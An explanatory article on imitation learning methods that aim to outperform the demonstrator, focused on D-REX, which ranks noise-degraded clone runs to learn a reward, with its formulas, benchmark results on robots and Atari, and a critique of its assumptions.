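# Surpassing a demonstrator by learning from deliberately degraded behaviour

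## Why imitation usually stops at the demonstrator's level

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator, a person or another program that already performs it. Engineers use it where showing a task is easier than specifying it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But recordings contain mistakes, and a program that copies them faithfully reproduces those mistakes too.

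The two standard ways of imitating a demonstrator both tend to produce a learner that performs only about as well as the demonstrator. Since 2019 a small line of research has tried to get past this limit. The learner copies the demonstrator, deliberately makes the copy worse by mixing in random actions, infers from the decline what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and then optimises for that.

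### A robot that runs

HalfCheetah is a simulated robot with a flat, two-legged body that runs forwards or backwards along a line. *Half Cheetah*, a page in the manual for Gymnasium, a library of test tasks, lists its parts. The robot's *state* is a list of 17 numbers giving the positions and speeds of its body parts. An *action* is a list of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each motorised joint. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions recorded when a policy runs for the standard 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

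At each step the robot earns a *reward* equal to its forward speed in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A cheetah moving at a steady 1 m/s with all six torques at 0.5 earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 per step. Its total reward over the whole run, called the *return*, is 850. Theorists often multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, so that the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

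An imitation learner sees only the demonstrator's trajectories, not the rewards. The demonstrator is pursuing some *true reward*, perhaps badly, and researchers use that reward at the end to evaluate the learner.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The state is the input, the demonstrator's action is the right answer, and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible:

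$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big]$$

This loss contains no reward term. If the demonstrator drags the cheetah's rear foot on three strides out of ten, the policy with the lowest loss drags it just as often. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, say that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this limit a performance "ceiling". A bigger network does not remove it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) links a policy's performance to how suboptimal its demonstrations are, as well as to model capacity and error on held-out data.

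The theory of cloning aims to match the demonstrator. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) take an arbitrary demonstrator, good or bad, and ask how small the gap between its return and the clone's can get. The classical bound on that gap is, up to a constant, $R \cdot H \cdot L$, where $R$ is the range of possible returns, $H$ the number of steps and $L$ the clone's error rate on states the demonstrator visited. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand makes the bound as large as $R$, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is this large because a mistake can take the clone into states missing from its training data, a case of covariate shift. For the logarithmic loss above, with a deterministic demonstrator and one policy shared across all steps, Foster and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to $R/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories,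 however long the task. Even closing the gap entirely would only make the clone's return equal to the demonstrator's.

The one real exception comes from changing how the clone picks its actions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first proves that a perfect clone of several experts cannot beat the best of them, because it reproduces the average of their action probabilities and so its expected reward is an average of theirs. The paper then changes how the clone uses those probabilities. For example, a single expert choosing among four moves who plays at random 40% of the time, and otherwise plays the best move, will play the best move with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A clone that samples from those probabilities is right 70% of the time, but one that always takes the most probable move is right every time.

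When a model imitates many experts, choosing the likeliest action amounts to taking a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained one chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games by players rated no higher than 1300. Both models reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose the likeliest move. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less diverse data. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but the model answered more than 80% of the queries correctly.

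All of this depends on the demonstrator's errors varying from one attempt to the next. If the cheetah's demonstrator drags the rear foot on nine strides out of ten, dragging it is the most likely action, and voting makes the fault permanent. To correct a habit like that, the learner needs some information about the goal of the running.

### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than fitting the actions themselves. Reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for that reward. It seems that a learner that recovered "run fast, waste little torque" from clumsy running should be able to run better than the demonstrator.

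What stands in the way is the meaning of "explains". In a common version, maximum-entropy IRL, the learner chooses a reward $r$ by solving

$$\min_{r}\Big(\max_{\pi}\big(H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the expected return of a policy under $r$, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $H$ is entropy, a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The inner maximum is the best any policy could do under $r$. The outer step picks the reward that leaves the demonstrator trailing that best by as little as possible. In other words, the method assumes the demonstrator is good and looks for a reward that makes it so.

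Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out where this leads. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a|s)\sum_{t}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\,|\,\pi)$$

which is a discounted count of how often the policy takes each action in each state. They prove that if nothing restricts or penalises the choice of reward, then IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The return of a policy under any reward whatever is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward, including the true one, and the long detour through the demonstrator's goals has come back to the demonstrator.

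The proof holds only if the reward can be chosen freely. Suppose the engineer allows only rewards that increase with forward speed. None of these makes a dragging foot optimal, and optimising one may well produce a better runner. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accordingly accept that IRL can perform similarly to the expert or even better. But in the cheetah's case, someone had to know beforehand that the goal was speed, and that knowledge did not come from the demonstrations.

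Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, does IRL with neural networks. A policy generates trajectories, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The discriminator has the form $D(s,a)=e^{f(s,a)}/(e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s))$, and the policy trains on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$ and is high wherever the behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two networks until the discriminator can no longer tell the two sets of pairs apart, and the learned reward is taken from $f$. Fu and colleagues further split $f$ into a reward and a term of the form $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. Adding such a term to a reward never changes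 which policy is optimal, and separating it out helps the reward carry over to altered environments. Their derivation assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, so AIRL also learns a reward that favours the demonstrator's bad habits.

### Two senses of "better than the demonstrator"

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give the phrase two exact meanings. Write $R^*$ for the true reward, $J(\cdot|R^*)$ for return under it, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations. A learned policy $\hat\pi$ surpasses the demonstrator's *average* performance if

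$$J(\hat\pi|R^*) > \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}J(\tau|R^*)$$

and it surpasses the *best demonstration* if its expected return under the true reward is higher than that of every single trajectory in the set. The second test is harder, and a bit unfair on the learner, since it sets a policy's average result against what may have been the demonstrator's one lucky run. With a single demonstration the two tests coincide.

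The same researchers tested clones on two simulated robots and seven Atari video games, using partly trained programs as demonstrators. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, which matches occupancy measures without recovering a reward. The figures for both learners are the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

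| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.75 | 737.5 |
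| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 | 364.8 |

In Pong, the clone scores above the average demonstration but well below the best one. Across the nine tasks in the table, clones score below the average demonstration in six and above the best only in Q*bert. These results roughly match what Brown, Goo and Niekum expect, which is that a clone usually matches the demonstrator's average, and does slightly better at most, if the demonstrator's mistakes are close to uniformly random.

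GAIL was an exception on Hopper, where it scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Ho and Ermon's theorem describes an ideal case in which the demonstrator's behaviour is known exactly and there is no penalty on the reward. A neural network trained on a handful of trajectories can perform better or worse than the demonstrator, and here it did better. Nothing in the method is designed to produce this improvement, and GAIL stayed below the best demonstration on the other eight tasks.

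### Learning from a ranking

If IRL goes astray by presuming that every demonstration is near-optimal, an obvious repair is to tell the learner which demonstrations are better than others. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with an algorithm they named T-REX, for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation. It takes trajectories in order from worst to best, and needs neither their scores nor the demonstrator's actions. A neural network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ assigns a reward to every state, and the sum over a trajectory $\tau$ is its learned return $\hat J(\tau)$. For each pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the ranking loss is

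$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}=\log\Big(1+e^{-(\hat J(\tau_j)-\hat J(\tau_i))}\Big)$$

The fraction on the left is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item wins a comparison with another. Suppose the better of two cheetah runs has a learned return of 3 and the worse has a learned return of 1. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.13. If the returns were equal, the loss would be $\log 2$, about 0.69, and if they were swapped, it would be $\log(1+e^{2})$, about 2.13.

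A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so in principle it explains every demonstration. But its ranking loss is 0.69 on every pair, higher than that of any reward that orders the pair correctly. The scale of the reward is still arbitrary. Doubling the two returns to 6 and 2 cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing their order, so T-REX rescales its learned rewards before reinforcement learning.

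T-REX can surpass the demonstrator because a reward can explain a ranking without making the top-ranked run optimal. If faster runs rank higher, a reward for speed fits the data, and the best gait under that reward may be one that nobody demonstrated. This isn't guaranteed, though, because the network could instead learn to reward something that merely accompanied speed in these recordings, and the loss would be just as low.

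Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into snippets and gives each snippet the rank of the demonstration it came from. For the robots, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. Some of the labels are wrong because a bad demonstration can contain a good stretch, but the researchers accepted this to get more data.

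T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. From HalfCheetah demonstrations that covered a distance of 12.5 at best, it learned a policy that covered 46.9. From better demonstrations, the best of which covered 89.9, it learned one that covered 143.4, compared with 199.1 for reinforcement learning on the true reward. But it scored zero in the game Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, and on one set of demonstrations for a robot called Ant, it covered 7.3 compared with a best of 54.6.

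In these headline experiments, the rankings came from the true scores rather than human judgments. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices matched the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and with these rankings T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Pong it beat the average demonstration but not the best. The researchers also ranked trajectories without human judges, by recording a program as it trained and assuming that later trajectories were better. On HalfCheetah, the results were about as good as with the true order.

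Ranking demonstrations by date works only if someone recorded a learner as it improved. Most collections instead hold a few recordings of one demonstrator at one level of skill, often so similar in quality that, as Brown, Goo and Niekum point out, a person would struggle to rank them. The ranking then has to come from another source.

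## Ranking behaviour by the amount of noise added to it

In Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), Brown and colleagues clone the demonstrator and run the clone many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. A run with few random actions is probably better than a run with many, so the researchers can rank the runs without watching them, knowing their scores or asking for anyone's opinion. As in T-REX, they then fit a reward to the ranking and train a new policy on that reward. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the two methods differ only in how they obtain the rankings, so any fault in the ranking loss affects both.

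The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that each increase in noise brings the clone's performance closer to that policy's. Brown and colleagues call this a weak assumption. They support it with a proof for a simplified setting and with measurements in which average return fell almost steadily as noise rose.

### From one recording to a hundred ranked runs

The cloning uses very little data. For HalfCheetah and the simulated one-legged robot Hopper, the researchers use a single recording of 1,000 steps, or 1,000 state-action pairs. For each Atari game, they use ten recordings. In these games, the state is a stack of four consecutive screen images, and the clone picks one of the game's valid actions.

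Next comes the noise. A robot's action is a list of $n$ torques, and at each step the noisy clone acts as follows:

$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_{BC}(s) & \text{with probability } 1-\eta\\[2pt] \text{a uniform draw from } [-1,1]^n & \text{with probability } \eta\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{BC}(s)$ is the clone's own choice in state $s$, and $\eta$ is the noise level. In a HalfCheetah run at $\eta=0.25$, all six torques are random on about 250 of the 1,000 steps. An Atari game has a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, which allows the researchers to write the probabilities out:

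$$\pi(a|s,\eta)=\begin{cases}1-\eta+\dfrac{\eta}{|\mathcal{A}|} & \text{if } a=\pi_{BC}(s)\\[6pt] \dfrac{\eta}{|\mathcal{A}|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The top line includes an extra $\eta/|\mathcal{A}|$ because a random draw sometimes selects the action the clone would have taken anyway. In a game with four actions, a clone at $\eta=0.5$ takes its preferred action with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125.

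The robots get 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each. The Atari games get five levels (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02), with 20 runs at each. Both schedules produce 100 new trajectories. The lowest Atari level is slightly above zero because a clone with no randomness often gets stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone that never presses it never resumes play.

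Ranking the runs takes no further work, because trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ whenever $\eta_j<\eta_i$. Two runs at the same level count as equal. The 100 Atari runs yield 4,000 ranked pairs and the 100 robot runs yield 4,750. Some of these rankings are bound to be wrong, since a lucky run at $\eta=0.5$ can easily beat an unlucky one at 0.45. On the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore discard pairs of noisy runs whose levels differ by less than 0.3. This leaves 105 of the 190 possible pairs of levels, and they report that discarding the rest made reward learning more stable.

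On Atari, the researchers also add four 500-step runs in which the player does nothing, and rank these below everything else. Without them, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and reinforcement learning sometimes produced a policy that stayed at the start screen, accumulating this reward. The researchers acknowledge that adding these runs builds in some knowledge of the task, namely that doing nothing is usually worse than trying. This is a small exception to their claim that D-REX needs only the demonstrations.

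### Which features earn credit

D-REX relies on random actions spoiling some aspects of a run and leaving others alone. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat R(s)=w^T\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ contains features of the state and $w$ contains their weights. Features that become less common as noise rises were probably part of what the demonstrator was trying to do, so they should get positive weights, while features that become more common are probably bad and should get negative ones. Brown and colleagues reason that a feature equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the true reward, so the learner can ignore it.

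In an invented example, a cheetah makes one run at each of three noise levels, and someone counts three features of each run: strides, stumbles and head bobs. The last column gives the learned return after the training step described below.

| Noise level η | Strides | Stumbles | Head bobs | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | −1.6 |

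All three weights start at zero, so the ranking loss starts at 0.69 on each pair. A step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much more of the feature the better run contains, averaged over the three pairs. The differences are 4, 4 and 8 for strides, −3, −3 and −6 for stumbles, and zero in every pair for head bobs. With a step size of 0.15, the new weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0, and the average loss drops to about 0.05.

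An unseen run with 14 strides, no stumbles and five head bobs would have a learned return of 5.6, well above the noiseless clone's 3.4. Reinforcement learning on this reward favours such runs, so the learner can end up better than the demonstrator.

Many different weights fit the ranking in this example. Any weight on head bobs adds the same amount to all three returns, so it cancels out of every comparison, and the data can't show whether the demonstrator cared about head bobs. Weights of 1 on strides and 1 on stumbles also put the runs in the right order, with returns of 12, 11 and 10, even though they reward stumbling. Training tends to avoid that solution because, among weight vectors of equal length, the one with strides and stumbles in the ratio 4 to −3 has the lowest loss. But that ratio comes from how fast noise changes the two counts, not from how much the demonstrator would mind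 a stumble.

Ranking by noise alone also does not distinguish the demonstrator's goals from its habits. If the demonstrator drags a rear foot and random torques interrupt the dragging, the dragging decreases as noise rises, just as strides do, and receives credit in the same way.

### Earlier methods with one level of noise

Researchers compared demonstrations with random behaviour before D-REX. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) compared them with trajectories from a uniformly random policy, using a reward linear in hand-chosen features. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) learned objectives for a robot's grasping and arm movements in a similar way, but compared the demonstrations with slightly perturbed versions of them.

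Both groups wanted the extra trajectories so they could estimate a sum used in maximum-entropy IRL. There, the probability of a trajectory is the exponential of its return, divided by the sum of such exponentials over every possible trajectory. Nobody can compute that sum for a realistic robot, so the researchers estimated it from a fixed sample of trajectories. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) later replaced the fixed sample with one that a policy keeps improving during training.

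In the method of Boularias and colleagues, the update for the weight $\theta_i$ of feature $i$ is, leaving out a small tolerance term,

$$\hat f_i-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau|\theta)\,f_i^{\tau}$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the average amount of the feature in the demonstrations, $f_i^\tau$ is the amount in a sampled trajectory, and $P(\tau|\theta)$ gives more weight to sampled trajectories with a high learned return. The weight goes up if the demonstrations contain more of the feature than the reweighted sample does. It worked well on a children's toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. From ten recorded catches and 1,000 sampled trajectories, Boularias and colleagues learned a reward that led to a success rate of 100%.

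Brown and colleagues describe both earlier methods as special cases of D-REX, with only one level of noise and a linear reward. This is a fair description of the data, but the earlier methods have a different training objective. Suppose the random sample in the cheetah example includes a run with 14 strides. As the weight on strides grows, this run increasingly dominates the reweighted average. Once that average passes the demonstrator's 10 strides, the update turns negative and lowers the weight, so training settles where the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's. The ranking loss doesn't hold the weight down in this way, because it only trains the reward to score the better run higher and never compares the learner with the demonstrator's level.

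D-REX also differs from DART, a 2017 cloning method that adds noise to the demonstrator's behaviour during recording. DART uses this noise to collect a wider range of states for the clone to learn from, not to rank behaviour.

### Training the reward and the new policy

Like T-REX, D-REX trains its reward network on snippets instead of whole trajectories. For the robot tasks, the snippets are at most 50 steps long, and Brown and colleagues average the rewards from three networks, each trained on its own set of 5,000 pairs. For Atari, they train one network per game on 40,000 pairs of snippets, each cut from a stretch of 50 to 200 frames.

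They also hide parts of the Atari screen, because a network could otherwise rely on the displayed score instead of learning what earns it. They hide the score and the number of lives in every game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they also hide the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers. In Enduro, a racing game, they cover the bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race.

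In the Atari comparisons, the snippet from the less noisy run must also start no earlier in the game than the one from the noisier run. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) explains that, without this rule, an early, worthless state from a good run could be paired with a late, valuable state from a bad run, and the label would favour the early one. The rule tends to make the learned reward rise as the game goes on.

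Crowley and colleagues also argue that these choices limit where D-REX works. They wanted to train robot boats to play capture the flag, a game in which a team can lose ground as well as gain it. A reward for that game has to be able to fall below its starting value, but the rule about starting times discourages this because early snippets are often ranked as the worse of the pair. Fifty steps of HalfCheetah contain the same motion several times, but two snippets from a long game may show different parts of the task, such as attacking and defending, in which case ranking one above the other makes little sense. Crowley and colleagues kept the noise-based ranking but compared whole runs, thinned out to save computing time. They also dropped any pair in which the supposedly better run had the lower score or the worse outcome, which requires a way of scoring runs that D-REX doesn't need.

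The last step is reinforcement learning on the learned reward. Brown and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on Atari. On Atari they first pass the reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The procedure uses reinforcement learning only in this last step, whereas AIRL must keep retraining a policy while it learns the reward, and many older IRL methods solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

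The *D-REX Project Page*, the researchers' summary, notes that a user can swap in a different imitation method, way of degrading the clone, preference-learning method or reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Scores on nine tasks

The demonstrators were partly trained PPO agents. Brown and colleagues chose versions that played much better than chance but much worse than a fully trained agent. This left plenty of room for improvement, and agents that had trained for longer provided better trajectories for testing.

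They used those better trajectories to check the learned reward before training any policy on it. On most tasks, its predicted returns correlated fairly strongly with the true returns, including for runs better than anything in the training data. In some games, the predictions also show what the network had learned. In Seaquest, the held-out screen with the lowest predicted reward showed the submarine one frame before a shark destroyed it.

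The main test is the true score of the final policy. The table below, with figures from Brown and colleagues, lists D-REX's scores beside the earlier ones for cloning and GAIL. The number after the ± sign is the standard deviation of D-REX's score, and the last column compares its average score with that of the best demonstration.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX | Change from best |
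|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | 2,072.0 ± 1,574.2 | +77% |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 972.9 ± 96.1 | +418% |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 7,220.0 ± 2,221.9 | +226% |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 29.75 | 0.3 | 94.7 ± 16.5 | +61% |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 ± 88.4 | +85% |
| Pong | 14.0 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 ± 9.8 | worse |
| Q*bert | 850.0 | 1,013.75 | 737.5 | 22,543.8 ± 7,434.1 | +2,552% |
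| Seaquest | 720.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 801.0 ± 4.4 | +11% |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1,122.5 ± 501.2 | +21% |

Beating the best demonstration is the harder of the two tests for surpassing a demonstrator, and D-REX passed it on eight of the nine tasks. It beat both cloning and GAIL on seven. On Hopper it beat cloning but not GAIL, and on Pong it did worse than cloning, GAIL and the demonstrator.

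The most surprising result is on HalfCheetah. The clone's return was negative, yet D-REX, starting from a clone of the same single recording, learned a policy with five times the demonstrator's return. So the clone doesn't have to perform well, as long as it performs worse when more noise is added.

These scores need some discounting. Each is the best of three training runs with different random seeds, as are the figures for cloning and GAIL. Someone using D-REX in practice would not have the true reward, so they could not identify the best run and should expect a lower score. The Hopper policy was also very inconsistent, despite its 77% improvement. One standard deviation below its average is a return of about 500, less than half that of the best demonstration. The very high Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game that allows almost unlimited points.

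Brown and colleagues exclude Q\*bert from their summary of the Atari results and report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration in the other six games. That average includes a 168% fall in Pong, which means little because Pong scores can be negative. The median change across the six games is 41%, so the summary is still reasonable.

An average can hide occasional disasters, so the researchers also compared the worst runs in the seven Atari games.

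| Game | Demonstrator's worst | Clone's worst | GAIL's worst | D-REX's worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 900 | 528 | 352 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 17 | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Enduro | 37 | 35 | 13 | 152 |
| Pong | −5 | −2 | −14 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 575 | 650 | 350 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 320 | 280 | 260 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 190 | 120 | 235 | 575 |

D-REX's worst score was higher than the other methods' worst scores in every game except Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21. In five games, its worst run beat the demonstrator's best. This is stronger evidence than the averages, although these runs also come from the best of the three seeds. There are no such figures for the robots, where Hopper would have been the interesting case.

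Longer survival could explain some of the Atari scores. A sigmoid makes the learned reward positive at every step, so a policy can collect more of it by staying alive, and in many games a player who survives longer also scores more. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained agents in the same way with a reward of only +1 per step. These agents scored 5,583.5 in Beam Rider, 68.85 in Breakout and 17,073.75 in Q*bert, beating the best demonstration in all three games. In Pong they scored −5.3, better than D-REX. D-REX outscored them by 29% in Beam Rider and 38% in Breakout, much smaller margins than its lead over the demonstrator.

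In Enduro and Seaquest, though, a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing, and agents rewarded only for surviving scored 0 and 1, respectively. In Space Invaders they scored 624, well short of the best demonstration. The evidence that D-REX learned something about the demonstrator's goal is strongest in these three games and in HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot moves.

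## Whether more noise always makes behaviour worse

Because D-REX ranks runs by noise level alone, it depends on noisier behaviour really being worse.

This doesn't have to hold for every pair of runs. Suppose one group of runs is better than another on average, but a fraction $q$ of the comparisons between them have the wrong label. If the learned return of the better group exceeds that of the worse group by $d$, the average ranking loss is

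$$(1-q)\log(1+e^{-d})+q\log(1+e^{d})$$

which is lowest at $d=\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. With 20% of the labels wrong, the best gap is 1.39. With 40% wrong, it shrinks to 0.41 but still has the right sign. The loss favours a reward that prefers the worse runs only when more than half the labels are wrong. This fits T-REX's success in most games with error-prone human rankings. Scattered exceptions therefore do limited harm. The real danger is a task in which average return rises with noise.

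### Counting the clone's mistakes

Brown and colleagues support the premise by counting mistakes. They assume a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, exactly one of which is best in each state, and a clone that picks the best one with the same probability $\beta$ everywhere. With probability $1-\eta$ the clone chooses its own action, and it is wrong with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\eta$ the action is random, and it is wrong with probability $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/|\mathcal{A}|$. The overall chance of a mistake is

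$$p(\eta)=(1-\beta)(1-\eta)+\eta\,\frac{|\mathcal{A}|-1}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

This is linear in $\eta$, with slope $\beta-1/|\mathcal{A}|$. Since $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ is the chance that a random guess is right, noise adds mistakes only if the clone does better than guessing. With four actions, the chance of a mistake at each step is as follows.

| Noise level η | Clone with β = 0.6 | Clone with β = 0.2 |
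|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The clone with $\beta=0.2$ gets slightly better with every increase in noise, so D-REX would rank its runs in reverse order.

Brown and colleagues simplify the formula for large action sets, where $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/|\mathcal{A}|$ is close to 1, to $p(\eta)\approx 1-\beta(1-\eta)$. Its slope is $\beta$, which is never negative, so the simplified formula omits the condition that the clone must beat chance. For the clone with $\beta=0.2$ and four actions, mistakes rise from 0.80 to 1 under this formula, when they actually fall to 0.75. Brown and colleagues do include the condition elsewhere in the paper, where they assume that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour.

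The researchers also assume that the states in a run are independent of each other. The number of mistakes in $T$ steps then follows a binomial distribution with mean $T\,p(\eta)$, and in a long run it is usually close to that mean. Over 1,000 steps, the clone with $\beta=0.6$ makes an average of 575 mistakes at $\eta=0.5$ and 557.5 at $\eta=0.45$, both with a standard deviation of about 16. The noisier run makes fewer mistakes in about one pair out of five. This almost never happens when the noise levels differ by 0.3, the smallest gap that Brown and colleagues keep for pairs of noisy robot runs.

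### From mistakes to lost return

Brown and colleagues write in their main text that noisier clones have lower expected returns with high probability, but their derivation is about the number of mistakes. A clone that makes more mistakes can still earn a higher return, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Moving the wrong way does no harm while the ball is far off, but the player loses the ball by doing so just before it lands.

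Treating states as independent also ignores how one action affects the next state. Random actions take a clone into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it probably picks the best action less often. As long as it still does better than chance there, its performance falls faster as noise increases, which supports the premise that more noise makes behaviour worse. But a random action can also move a clone out of a state it handles badly, which weakens the premise.

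The derivation does not apply to the robot tasks. Torques vary continuously, so there is no finite set of actions to count, and a slightly wrong torque may be almost as good as the right one.

To allow for mistakes that lead to further mistakes, Brown and colleagues add a bound from the theory of behavioural cloning. They write it with $J$, their symbol for return. Taken that way, it is an upper limit on the clone's return that lies above the optimal policy's return, which is true of any policy and therefore uninformative. It makes sense only for expected cost $C$, which a policy tries to keep low:

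$$C(\pi_\eta)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\big(1-\beta(1-\eta)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\eta$ is the clone at noise level $\eta$ and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The right-hand side grows with $\eta$, but a rising upper limit on the cost doesn't mean that the cost itself rises, so this doesn't prove the researchers' claim that the clone falls further and further behind the expert. The limit is also very loose. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can accumulate a cost above 1,000 in 1,000 steps, yet for $\beta=0.6$ the last term is 400,000 even without noise.

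### Measured curves

The better evidence comes from running noisy clones and scoring them with the true reward, which Brown and colleagues did for Hopper, HalfCheetah and the seven Atari games. With little noise, the clones tended to score about as well as the average demonstration. As noise rose, their average return fell almost steadily to that of a uniformly random policy.

These curves support the premise on average, but they are fairly coarse. Each point on the robot curves averages only five runs. Each Atari point averages 20 runs, but there are points at only five noise levels (0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so a rise and fall between 0.01 and 0.25 would not show up.

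In HalfCheetah, too, returns could not fall far as noise increased. The square of a uniformly random torque averages 1/3, so the penalty for six random torques is 0.1 × 6 × 1/3 = 0.2 per step. A cheetah that acts randomly and makes no progress therefore earns about −200 over 1,000 steps. The clone in the main results averaged −115.9, with a standard deviation of 179.8. If the clone in the noise experiment had a similar mean and spread, the standard error of a five-run average near $\eta=0$ was about 80, almost as large as the entire drop to random behaviour. D-REX still learned a good running policy on this task, which suggests that many unreliable comparisons can together provide a useful signal.

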